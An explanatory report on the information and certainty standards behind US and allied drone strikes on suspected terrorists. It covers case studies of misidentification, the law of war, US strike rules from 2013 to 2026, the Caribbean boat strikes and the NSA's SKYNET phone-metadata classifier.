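# What a decision-maker needs to know before a drone strike on a suspected terrorist

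## The strike decision and what has to be known

A drone strike on a suspected terrorist is an attack from a remotely piloted aircraft on a particular person, or a few people together, who a government believes belong to an armed group. The United States began the practice in 2001. Swan (2019) estimates in *Drone Strikes* that the Central Intelligence Agency fired about forty missiles from drones over Afghanistan within two months of the September 11 attacks. The United States has since carried out thousands of strikes on several continents. Britain and Israel have also killed people with armed drones.

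Analysts assemble a file on a person, and someone recommends a strike. The strike approval authority, the commander or official with power over that particular strike, then approves or rejects it. This person rarely has first-hand knowledge of the target, so the decision can be no better than the information other people provide, and it depends heavily on whether they report their doubts along with their findings.

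### From file to launch

On 1 April 2018 a secret US task force fired on a truck near El Buur, in Somalia. It had spent months on "target development", which means building a file to support proposing someone for attack, according to an investigation by The Intercept republished in Sahan Journal. US Africa Command, which runs American operations on the continent, described the vehicle as carrying a leader of al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, and his associates, in a statement quoted in Garowe Online's *For the first time, US military acknowledges civilian casualties in Somalia* (2019). The Command first announced that the strike had killed five militants and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child had died, according to PBS's *U.S. military admits civilian deaths in Somalia airstrike* (2019). The Pulitzer Center (2023) names them as Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and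 her daughter Mariam Shilow Muse, aged 4.

The drone crew, a pilot and a sensor operator, watches the suspect most closely. In many cases the sensor operator also guides the weapon. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* explains that both contribute to a pattern of life, a record of a person's movements, contacts and habits that observers build up over time, and that both must confirm the target during an attack. A round-the-clock patrol needs a much larger staff. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) lists 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators, a video crew of 30, and 12 specialists in signals intelligence, the interception of phones and radios.

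The video analysts, or screeners, watch the crew's footage and type what they notice into a chat channel. In Truthout's *Reaping the Rewards*, one screener says an observation is hard to take back once typed, because the people at the controls have already absorbed it and tend to interpret it in the most hostile way. A signals analyst, who has no video, may be able to report that a certain phone is in the truck but can only infer who is carrying it.

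Warnings can also become weaker as people relay them. In 2010 US forces attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, because they believed the vehicles were carrying Taliban fighters towards a special forces team. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) reports that as many as 23 civilians were killed. According to the transcript discussed in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the screeners reported two children in one vehicle. The crew's mission coordinator read the message aloud and said he had not seen two children. The pilot then told the controller on the ground that the screeners were calling two "possible" children. He later told an investigator that the crew said "possible" when it was unsure of a screener's call. The pilot had therefore passed on the crew's doubt to the controller as if it were the screeners' own.

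Before the El Buur strike, analysts disagreed about who was in the vehicle and felt pressure to launch as quickly as possible, according to an internal review summarised by 1619 Education. They could not agree on how many passengers there were. The task force fired anyway, mistook the woman and child for an adult man, and killed them in a follow-up strike as they ran from the truck. The Pulitzer Center reports that the unit that carried out the attack also investigated it and concluded that its members had followed standard procedure. If that conclusion is right, the procedure allowed a launch while analysts still disagreed about the number of passengers.

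A legal adviser (in US forces, a military lawyer or judge advocate) counsels the commander on the law and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may fire. The lawyer can assess whether the facts as stated would justify the attack, but usually has much less ability to check those facts. Legal review may also be getting weaker in the United States. *The Dangers of Hegseth's "Warfighter" Ethos*, a critical opinion piece from Homeland Security News Wire, recounts how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the most senior military lawyers and, in March 2026, ordered an overhaul of the military's legal offices.

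The approver is the last person in the chain. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* describes leaked documents on strikes in Yemen and Somalia, which suggest a single line of approval running up to the president. The more senior the approver, the more people have passed along a screener's typed line before it reaches him.

### Five questions

An approver needs a recommendation that covers who the suspect is, whether he can lawfully be attacked, whether he is the person now in view, who else is there, and what would happen if the strike were delayed.

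Military staffs combine the first three questions into positive identification, which is the judgement, to a stated standard of certainty, that the person or object in view is the intended and lawful target. But one answer can be wrong even when the others are right. Analysts may know exactly who a man is and be wrong about what he does, or they may be right about both and follow the wrong car.

A signature strike targets people whose names are unknown because their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. In a strike on a named man, pattern of life supports other evidence of his identity, but in a signature strike it may be nearly all the evidence there is. Davis, McNerney and Greenberg report in *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that critics complain some of the people struck were neither combatants in a war zone nor positively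 identified as terrorist leaders.

An Israeli attack at Gaza harbour on 16 July 2014 shows how hard the third and fourth questions are to answer. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) reconstructs the attack from the state's court filings. Israeli forces had intelligence that operatives of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, would gather in a compound there. Drone operators saw figures running towards a container that Israeli forces had hit the day before, classed them as operatives, and fired. The first missile killed one boy. The second killed three more on the public beach as they fled. All four were from the Bakr family and aged 10 or 11. Four other children were injured, although the drone team had identified only three or four figures.

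The Attorney General's office later accepted that an observer on the ground could easily have seen that these were children, but an expert who reviewed the footage for the military found it very difficult to tell from the air. The forces had relied on that footage to establish that no civilians were present. A naval intelligence officer said that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling" the figures were adults. The forces believed that only Hamas members could enter the compound because they understood that it had a fence and a guarded gate, but they did not use the drone to check for either. In effect, they had already identified the figures from the file, and the video seemed to confirm this because it was too poor to show otherwise.

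Krebs chose her cases because they went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often aerial video misleads people. She accepts that the video supplies essential information about targets and bystanders, but argues that viewers do not notice what is missing from it, and that vivid footage can draw their attention away from duller evidence, such as a report about a gate.

The fourth question requires a forecast of harm to bystanders, which the military calls a collateral damage estimate. The fifth concerns the risks of waiting for more information, since the target may escape or carry out an attack. But another hour of observation may also reveal that a child is present, and an approver who hears only about the risks of waiting will always have a reason to hurry.

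### The law behind the questions

Answering these questions is good practice, and in an armed conflict it is also a legal duty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, is the fullest written statement of the rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that customary law binds its forces to the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

The principle of distinction limits attacks to combatants and other military objectives. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A decision-maker therefore needs to know what the suspect does or what force he belongs to, as well as his name. The same article contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and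 direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Applying that rule requires knowing who else is there and honestly assessing what the suspect's death would achieve, because overstating his importance makes more civilian deaths appear permissible.

The precautions in Article 57 require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and those who carry it out to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The duty to check therefore continues until launch, so an approval based on the previous day's identification is not enough. What counts as feasible depends partly on the time available, so the consequences of delay are also part of the legal judgement.

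Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about his status. American military lawyers have argued for a decade about how far this binds them. In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, in 2015, the Defense Department denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It feared that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The department reversed itself in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates that he is a military objective.

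*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) details the Manual's new wording, which requires a commander to hold an honest and genuine belief that the person is a lawful target but sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces, and the advantage expected from the attack. Speculation is not enough. The Manual gives the example that being male and of military age does not alone make someone a target. A commander who acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions may still attack with "some doubt" remaining. The commander must start by presuming that the person is a civilian, but the Manual does not fix how much information overcomes that presumption, so two careful commanders could read the same file, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

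The revision also lists examples of precautions. Commanders can review the reliability of the information behind an identification, check the location against lists of protected sites, recheck targets they approved earlier, and confirm at the moment of attack that the person in view is the intended target. Members of Congress who had pressed for the change still object to the Manual's phrase "feasible precautions". They want "all feasible precautions", which is closer to Article 57.

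It is unclear whether any of this changes practice. Michael Meier, the US Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, argued in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the new text describes what American forces already did. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in a companion post also titled *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, dispute the word "presumption". A later post in the series reports that a search of the public edition of US joint targeting doctrine, done to test Meier's claim, found neither "presume" nor "presumption". That is weak evidence against his claim, since staffs can follow a practice without using the word for it, and the current edition is not public. But it does mean that outsiders have little way to confirm that targeting staffs work from the presumption.

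### Away from the battlefield

All of this assumes an armed conflict, but many drone strikes take place where it is disputed whether one exists. Davis and colleagues set out the law as a series of steps. A government must first justify the strike under the United Nations Charter, which forbids force against another state except in certain cases, chiefly self-defence against an armed attack or the consent of the state where the strike takes place. It must then determine whether there is an armed conflict, which depends on how intense and prolonged the violence is and how organised the group is. If there is, the law of war applies. Otherwise, the government must meet the stricter test of human rights law, which permits the killing only if it is required to protect life and no non-lethal alternative exists.

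In war, forces may attack an enemy commander while he sleeps. Under the human rights test, the person writing the recommendation would have to show that the commander poses a threat to life that only killing him can stop, and explain why nobody could arrest him instead. His rank and past crimes count only so far as they bear on that threat.

Some lawyers conclude that even accurate identification cannot make most such killings lawful. Casey-Maslen accepts that armed drones may satisfy the law of war on a battlefield, but argues that strikes elsewhere will often violate fundamental human rights. If no armed conflict exists, this argument is hard to rebut, because knowing exactly who a man is does not establish that he is about to kill anyone. Months of target development improve the identification but weaken the claim of urgency, since a state with time to record a man's daily habits may have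 had time to try to capture him. The host government's consent does not solve the problem either. *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* argues that because states owe human rights obligations to individuals, one state cannot consent to another's violating them. On this view, self-defence justifies the incursion into the host state's territory but does not affect the target's right to life.

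Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) takes a similar position on US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, calling them extrajudicial executions. The attacks had killed at least 221 people by August 2026. If law enforcement rules govern them, as Human Rights Watch maintains, the charge would stand even if US forces had correctly identified everyone aboard.

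Governments reply in two ways. The United States claims to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaida, the Taliban and associated forces, which would bring its strikes under the law of war and remove the general duty to attempt an arrest. Swan finds that the American position departs from general international understanding on numerous points, and that together these departures are serious enough to trouble the rule of law. The second reply is self-defence. International law allows a state to act against an imminent attack before it happens. A duty to arrest means little where no police force can reach the plotter, and a government that waits until a bomber sets out may lose its last chance to stop him.

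Britain relied on self-defence when one of its drones killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in the Raqqa area of Syria on 21 August 2015. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), the strike also killed two other people and was the first British drone strike on a terrorist target outside a military campaign. The committee saw intelligence reports and agreed that Khan posed a serious threat. But ministers withheld key documents, including a submission they had received before the strike. BBC's *'Lack of transparency' over drone strike, committee finds* reports that the members could not assess how ministers had equated the threat with an armed attack by a state, and so they could not check the justification for killing him.

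The two sides' main disagreement is over that step. Davis and colleagues list the questions that the law leaves open: how specific a plot must be, how certain the government must be of it, and whether earlier attacks count towards the imminence of the next. The self-defence argument is persuasive when intelligence points to a plot under way and the plotter is out of reach, but it weakens the longer a suspect's name stays on a list. An approver should at least know which body of law the staff have assumed, because a file that meets the requirements of one may fall far short of the other's.

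### Probability and confidence

Under either body of law, someone has to say how strong each answer is. The US standard for doing so is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets out for all American intelligence agencies. It separates two things that ordinary speech runs together. Probability is how likely a claim is to be true. Analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are, including the number and quality of the sources. For probability, analysts must use fixed terms:

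| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Suppose two analysts each put the chance that the man in a courtyard is the man on file at 75 per cent. The first has several independent sources and weeks of observation, while the second has a single informant of unknown reliability, so the first can be much more confident in the estimate. One more report would barely change the first estimate but could move the second to 40 or 95 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth more in the second case, if new information is likely to arrive. An approver who hears only "likely" cannot tell the two cases apart.

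The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A busy reader of "we have high confidence that he is likely there" may remember only the first half. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive did not define confidence levels, so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. Two agencies may both report "moderate confidence" based on evidence of quite different quality, so the approver does better to ask what the evidence is.

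Analysts must also distinguish the intelligence from their own assumptions, consider other explanations, and point out significant disagreements to the reader. The fence at Gaza harbour was an assumption that analysts should have stated openly. The argument over the passengers at El Buur was a significant disagreement. The directive covers formal analytic products, and a line typed into a chat channel probably does not count as one, even though it may be the last analysis before a launch.

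Even when analysts express probability in fixed terms, the approver has to combine their judgements. Analysts might judge it very likely that a named man commands an armed group, and very likely that the man in view is him. If each judgement has a 90 per cent chance of being right and the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the bottom of the "very likely" band, the combined chance is 64 per cent, which is only "likely". There is then a 36 per cent chance that the strike would hit the wrong man or a man who does not command the group.

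## US rules on certainty, from the 2013 guidance to the boat strikes

The law of war requires a commander to check who a person is, but it does not specify how sure he must be. Since 2013, American presidents have partly filled that gap with written rules for strikes away from battlefields. The rules use two standards, near certainty and the less strict reasonable certainty. Because the rules are policy, a president can rewrite them or waive them for a single strike. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that he could do so without the public ever knowing.

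### The 2013 guidance

Barack Obama's administration issued *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* on 22 May 2013 and released a redacted copy in 2016. The guidance applied outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", meaning war zones. An agency could mark a person for killing only if it knew his identity and his activities, not just his membership of al-Qaida, posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

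Approving a name did not by itself permit a strike. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agency carrying out the strike needed near certainty that the man was the lawful target and was at the place it meant to hit. It also needed near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. It had to find that capture was not feasible at the time, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no reasonable alternative to killing him would work. One further condition is redacted in the released text.

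To get a name approved, the agency sent a nomination file to a committee of deputy heads of departments and agencies, among them State, Defense, Justice and the CIA. A standard file contained at least:

- a profile of the man, drawn from all the relevant reports in circulation among the intelligence agencies
- a separate assessment by the National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence on terrorism from across the government
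- a description of the operational plan the strike would come under, with any time limit
- the agency or agencies that would carry it out
- a summary of the legal assessment
- the findings that capture was not feasible and that the local government could not or would not act, with the analysis behind them

The profile had to note gaps in the intelligence and any inconclusive or contradictory reports. The deputies had to consider credible information that cast doubt on the case. For a proposed capture, the profile also had to explain any disagreement among the intelligence agencies. The released passage on killing has no such requirement, although one may be in the blacked-out list that follows it. Its absence would be strange, because a killing, unlike a capture, can't be undone if the dissenting analysts turn out to be right.

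If the department heads all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after notifying the president, but could not delegate that decision. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided.

The file could not show whether the man seen on video months later was the man in the profile. The people watching the video had to decide that at the time by applying the near-certainty tests.

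The guidance also allowed strikes on targets other than identified individuals, such as an explosives store or a vehicle rigged as a bomb. For these strikes, the agency needed near certainty that a lawful target of that kind was present. It still had to use all reasonably available resources to identify the people it was about to kill.

### The wedding convoy near Radda

On 12 December 2013, less than seven months after the guidance was issued, a US drone fired on a convoy of eleven vehicles near Radda, in central Yemen. The attack killed at least twelve men and wounded at least fifteen people. Yemen was not an area of active hostilities, so the near-certainty standard should have applied.

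Unnamed American officials told reporters that the target was Shawqi al-Badani, a member of al-Qaida's Yemeni branch. They blamed him for a plot that had led the United States to close embassies that August. They said that the strike wounded him but he escaped, and that the dead were militants. Unnamed officials later told the Associated Press that internal reviews had found only al-Qaida members among the dead, but the government did not publish the evidence.

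Relatives and witnesses told Human Rights Watch that the convoy was taking a bride to her husband's village and that everyone in it was a civilian. *A Wedding That Became a Funeral*, the organisation's February 2014 report, concluded that the convoy was a wedding procession and that some, if not all, of the dead and wounded were civilians. It did not rule out that al-Qaida members were travelling with them. Local authorities gave the families money and rifles, a customary form of apology. That counts against the claim that all the dead were militants, although officials may have paid partly to prevent a feud.

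In both accounts, a drone hit a line of vehicles full of men. The accounts differ over who the men were, which is much harder to see from the air. The guidance defined non-combatants as people the law of war protects from attack, so whether a passenger counted as one depended on an earlier judgement about his affiliation. Analysts who assumed that anyone travelling with al-Badani belonged to his group could have been nearly certain that no non-combatants were present and still have been wrong about every passenger. Seeing weapons would have helped them little, because men in rural Yemen commonly carry rifles, including at weddings.

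An approver therefore needed to know how the analysts had classed the other men as militants, and whether anyone had considered that the convoy might be a wedding. If al-Badani was there, US forces could have waited for him to leave the procession. They might have lost him by waiting, but the officials themselves said that he got away after the strike.

### The rules since 2017

Donald Trump's first administration replaced the guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). The new rules applied the threat test to the group instead of the person. Agencies could attack a group's members if the United States could lawfully fight the group and the group was engaged in hostilities against the country or posed a continuing, imminent threat to it. Removing the target only had to be "reasonably necessary" to efforts against the group.

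Under this system, agencies proposed "operating principles", which could cover a whole campaign and did not have to distinguish named individuals from other targets. Once officials had approved the principles, commanders could choose targets within them. The 2013 guidance had required a first written account of a strike within 48 hours, but the 2017 rules allowed 14 days from the end of an operation or campaign.

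The 2017 text still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be hurt, but it let agencies propose "variations". According to a press report reprinted by Gulf News in 2021, Joe Biden's officials reviewed the arrangements and found that the principles for certain countries often required near certainty that women and children would not be hurt, but only reasonable certainty for civilian men. That was a large concession, because men are the civilians an analyst is most likely to mistake for fighters, and all the dead at Radda were men.

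Biden suspended these rules on his first day in office and in October 2022 signed the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. It required the president to approve each named target. The target had to belong to an approved terrorist group and pose a continuing, imminent threat himself. Before firing, the agency needed near certainty that he was a member of the group and that no non-combatant would be hurt. The government blacked out the standard for deciding that the person in view was the approved target. The New York Times' *Biden Rules Tighten Limits on Drone Strikes* (2023) inferred from the length of the redaction that the missing words are "reasonable certainty".

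If that inference is right, an operator could fire while nearly certain that a man was a militant but only reasonably certain which militant he was. The two judgements are consistent if they rest on separate evidence, for instance if analysts have watched the man command fighters. But often the evidence of membership is in a file about a named person, so any doubt that the man in view is that person is also doubt that he is a militant. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who worked on the Obama and Trump rules, told The New York Times that a lower standard for identity would be notable after misidentifications such as the one in Kabul in 2021.

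The 2022 rules also exempted strikes in defence of American forces and of partner forces under attack or facing imminent attack. According to The New York Times, most American drone strikes in the preceding years had taken place in Somalia on that basis. The stricter procedure therefore did not cover the most common kind of American drone strike.

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, sent to Congress in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then signed a directive that relaxed limits on commanders and, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, widened the range of people they could target. The 2017 rules remain in force in late 2026 unless the government has replaced them since February. The operating principles approved under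 them are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lower standard for men has returned.

| Rules | Whom agencies may target | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A known person who poses a continuing, imminent threat, with a separate procedure for other targets | Near certainty that he is the lawful target and is present | Near certainty |
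| 2017 | Targets belonging to a group that is fighting or threatening the United States | Blacked out | Near certainty, with variations; often reasonable certainty for men |
| 2022 | A person approved by the president who belongs to an approved group and poses a continuing, imminent threat, unless the president grants a variance | Near certainty that he is a member; the standard for matching him to the approved name is blacked out, possibly reasonable certainty | Near certainty |
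| From January 2025 | As in 2017 | As in 2017, still blacked out | Near certainty, with any variations secret |

### A standard without a number

No released text gives a percentage for near certainty or reasonable certainty. The 2013 guidance required agencies to establish common procedures for assessing near certainty, so a figure may exist in an unpublished document. Obama called near certainty the highest standard the government could set, but it did not prevent a January 2015 strike that killed two hostages. Just Security treats what the standard means in practice as an open question, noting that a later strike in Somalia under the same standard reportedly caused an unexpected casualty.

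The closest official figure for "near certainty" comes from the intelligence directive on analytic standards, which defines "nearly certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. The public parts of the strike rules do not refer to it. If the rules used that range, about five of every hundred strikes that only just met the standard would hurt a non-combatant. A few such strikes would be consistent with the standard, but fifteen would suggest that analysts were overconfident or that commanders were ignoring the rule. Nobody can make that comparison without a set figure and a trustworthy count of the dead. Without a set figure, two officials can also both report near certainty when one means 90 per cent and the other 99.

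### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed all eleven people aboard. The Trump administration said they were trafficking drugs for a group it had designated as terrorist. US forces have since attacked dozens more boats there and in the eastern Pacific, using armed drones and crewed aircraft. *Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026) counts 63 attacks and 221 deaths by mid-July 2026. It was written for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group that opposes the campaign.

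A strike in the Caribbean on 30 November killed six people and brought the campaign's death toll to at least 246, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) notes that it was the first strike the military had announced since 27 October. On these figures, the killing has slowed, with about 25 deaths in the four and a half months after mid-July.

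The White House justifies the strikes as self-defence, ordered under the president's constitutional powers. Its February report does not state whether the 2017 rules apply to them. The Justice Department has written a secret legal opinion, whose argument several officials described to the journalist Turse (2026, *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*). They said it treats drugs aboard a boat as a lawful military target because the drugs earn money for cartels with which the administration claims to be at war.

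Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, attended a Pentagon briefing on 30 October 2025. She told The Intercept that the briefers admitted they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed (*Trump Administration Admits It Doesn't Know Who Exactly It's Killing*, 2025). They said they did "not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels" and only had to show a connection to a designated organisation or an affiliate. Two officials said the administration had withdrawn the military lawyers at the last moment, so nobody there could fully explain the legal basis for the strikes.

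Other accounts from Congress are similar. Latin Times, citing CNN, reports that at a November 2025 briefing by Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, officials acknowledged that they did not necessarily know who each person aboard was, and said that intelligence linked the vessels to trafficking organisations. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said of the first boat that the government might have known the identities of one or two of the eleven. By June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine, also a Democrat, had disclosed that the criteria for choosing a target did not include the presence of drugs.

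The administration's public statements are much more confident. The Pentagon's press secretary said in December 2025 that intelligence "confirms who these people are". Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, reportedly told lawmakers that intelligence officials had verified the identities of all eleven men and validated them as targets. US Southern Command, which runs American operations in the region, told Turse that everyone killed was an affiliated member of a designated organisation and transporting illicit material. After the November 2026 strike, the command again cited "confirmed intelligence" but gave no evidence that the boat was carrying drugs, according to CBS News.

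These claims conflict less if the intelligence is mostly about boats. In its November statement, Southern Command said that intelligence had confirmed the vessel was involved in trafficking, but it did not name anyone aboard. A phone intercept or an informant might well establish that a boat belongs to a smuggling ring without showing who is on it. Most of the officials who spoke to Turse believed that the boats were involved in some illicit trade.

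The military then relies largely on the label "affiliate" to treat the people on a suspect boat as lawful targets. Officials who attended later briefings on the first strike told Turse that the military had classed one of the dead as a member of a designated organisation and ten as affiliates. They found the explanation vague, but had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate. If they understood it correctly, the military could confirm that every man aboard was an affiliate without learning what any of them did for the organisation.

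The number of people on the first boat should have prompted someone to look for another explanation, because such boats usually have a crew of two or three, according to InSight Crime, a research group that studies organised crime in the Americas. An officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff later told a closed briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking, according to Turse's sources. Special Operations Command said it knew of no such allegation. One of the dead, Luis Martínez, smuggled both drugs and people, according to acquaintances who spoke to the Associated Press. An analyst could have been right about Martínez and the cocaine and still have missed that other men aboard were passengers.

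The US Coast Guard's records give some idea of how often suspicion of a boat is wrong. Between September 2024 and early October 2025 it stopped 212 boats suspected of carrying drugs towards the United States, and 41 of them, or 19 per cent, had no contraband. If the same share applied to the 67 boats that Isacson and Walsh count as struck by mid-July 2026, about thirteen would have had none. This estimate is rough because the military may demand better intelligence before it fires than the Coast Guard does before it stops a boat, and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reached them. Rubio told senators that forces have called off strikes because of doubt, which suggests that they apply some test. But Southern Command told the Pentagon's inspector general that it could not publicly explain how it chooses between striking a boat and stopping it.

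Boarding the boat would have prevented the mistake that Ecuadorian fishermen allege in a lawsuit. They say two armed drones from a US vessel hit their boat in March 2026, severely burning two of its crew of 17. According to Freedom Bunker, Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, an ally already had the best available evidence about the boat, and whoever approved the strike either never received it or disregarded it.

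The government also had little success proving its case against survivors. Jacobs said the briefers admitted that they could not hold or try the survivors of one strike because they lacked the evidence. As a result, nobody outside the government has tested the intelligence, even in the few cases where someone survived to be tried. This does not prove that the intelligence was poor, since a criminal court demands a high standard of proof and the government may have wanted to protect its sources.

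Two men survived the first missile on 2 September and climbed onto the overturned hull. US forces watched them for about 45 minutes while Bradley took legal advice, then killed them. Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*, reports that both men waved at the aircraft, and that Bradley did not regard this as surrender. The Law of War Manual forbids attacks on people left helpless by shipwreck. The Defense Department and several Republican members of Congress reply that the men may still have been in the fight. But the men had no working boat to escape in, and US forces did not need to hurry, because they could have kept watching while they sent a ship to pick the men up.

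The official casualty figures cannot show errors of this kind either. Two officials told Turse (*Total Whitewash*, 2026) that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress counted no civilians among those killed by boat strikes in 2025. If the military treats everyone aboard a targeted boat as a "narco-terrorist", it will count no civilians even when it strikes the wrong boat.

The boat campaign would not have satisfied the 2013 guidance as written. The military did not know the identity of everyone it meant to kill, and the Coast Guard was still stopping boats in the same waters, so capture was often feasible. The 2017 rules are less strict, because they base the threat assessment on the group and allow strikes on unidentified people. But they still call for near certainty that no non-combatant will be hurt. A planner who does not know who is aboard can meet that standard only by treating everyone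 on the boat as a combatant.

### Dangerous people who escape

Those who favour looser rules argue that a strict standard can also lead to deaths, because a planner who survives when analysts are only 85 per cent sure may go on to kill dozens of people. Militants who know the rule can also protect themselves by living among families. The 2017 rules took account of this by listing the risks of not striking among the factors for reviewers to consider, which the visible part of the 2013 list does not include. Thomas Bossert, who helped oversee the drafting of the 2017 rules, said in a report reprinted by Gulf News that nobody should discard them without examining their results.

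How sure an approver should be depends on how much harm waiting could do. Let *H* be the harm of killing the wrong man, *D* the loss expected from waiting if he is the right one, and *p* the probability that he is the right one. Striking does more good than harm only when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, so *p* must exceed *H* / (*H* + *D*). A threshold of 95 per cent therefore treats a mistaken killing as 19 times as bad as the loss from waiting. That is reasonable if analysts can expect to find the man again next week. If he is driving a bomb towards a market, *D* may be as large as *H* or larger, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent or below. The legal duties apply whatever the result of this calculation, but near certainty is easiest to defend as a requirement when waiting would do little harm.

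Delaying a strike on the boats seems to do little harm. Isacson and Walsh quote a former Coast Guard commander and a former naval officer, who write that American forces have stopped more than a thousand vessels without deliberately killing anyone. Rubio argues that seizures do not work because cartels plan for the loss of some cargo, and that only destroying boats will deter them. That is an argument for a harsher campaign, but it does not make striking any one boat more urgent. Bradley told lawmakers that the first boat was on its way to meet a larger vessel bound for Suriname, according to a CNN report relayed by Common Dreams.

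The case for requiring less certainty is stronger when the target is a terrorist leader in a place no police force can reach. Military leaders complained that White House involvement under Biden made them too slow to hit targets before they moved, an official told Air Force Times (2025). But a president can address that complaint by letting a general approve strikes, without lowering the required certainty. The 2013 guidance had an expedited procedure for fleeting opportunities that normally kept both near-certainty tests. Lowering the standard saves time only when the missing information would have taken time to collect, which means striking with less knowledge of the target.

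Neither side has good evidence on how many deaths each standard leads to. Biden's review tried to compare civilian casualties under the two earlier systems, but it slowed down partly because officials disputed the military's figures. Deaths that result from not striking are even harder to count, because governments rarely publish what happened to people they decided not to kill. In the boat campaign, the Coast Guard could collect some of that evidence by stopping boats when commanders call off a strike because they are unsure, and recording who and what was aboard.

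## Identification from phone records: SKYNET and Operation Haymaker

Staff have to connect a name in a file to a person a drone can follow, and they often use a mobile phone to do it. Analysts can search phone records for people who behave like known militants, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to do in Pakistan with a program called SKYNET, but the search can pick out an innocent person with similar habits. Or they can start with a named man, find a phone they believe is his, and follow whoever carries it, as American forces did in Afghanistan. If someone else is carrying the phone, the drone can end up following the wrong man.

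### A search for couriers

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaida, sent messages by courier, and the CIA found his hiding place partly by tracking one courier's calls. In June 2012, NSA analysts presented slides on an attempt to find more couriers from metadata, meaning records of which phones were in contact, when and where, but not of what anyone said. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides.

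The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the NSA analysts' slides. The analysts started with seven phones they believed al-Qaida's couriers used. They then scanned about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, seen in Pakistan, leaving out any that had travelled beyond Pakistan and Afghanistan, and described each phone by some 80 features of its movements and calls. They chose not to trace calls outwards from those seven phones, so a phone could score highly without ever having contacted a suspect. A companion presentation, described by The Intercept (2015), lists some of the habits that interested the analysts: trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight journeys, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and receiving calls without making any.

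Their first method compared each phone with the average of the known couriers, and it worked badly. They then tried a random forest, a standard technique that builds many decision trees and combines their results into a score. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions based on a random part of the data. To test the model, they removed one courier's phone from the training data, trained the model on the others, and checked whether it could pick that phone out from ordinary ones. They repeated this for all seven couriers. With the cut-off set to catch half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the ordinary phones. When the analysts added phones mentioned in NSA reports about couriers to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

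### Ahmad Zaidan

Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaida and the Muslim Brotherhood, and lists his employer. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either. The NSA declined to explain the label, and the presentation contains no evidence for it. Zaidan already had a number on a US terrorism watchlist, so the accusation apparently came before the score.

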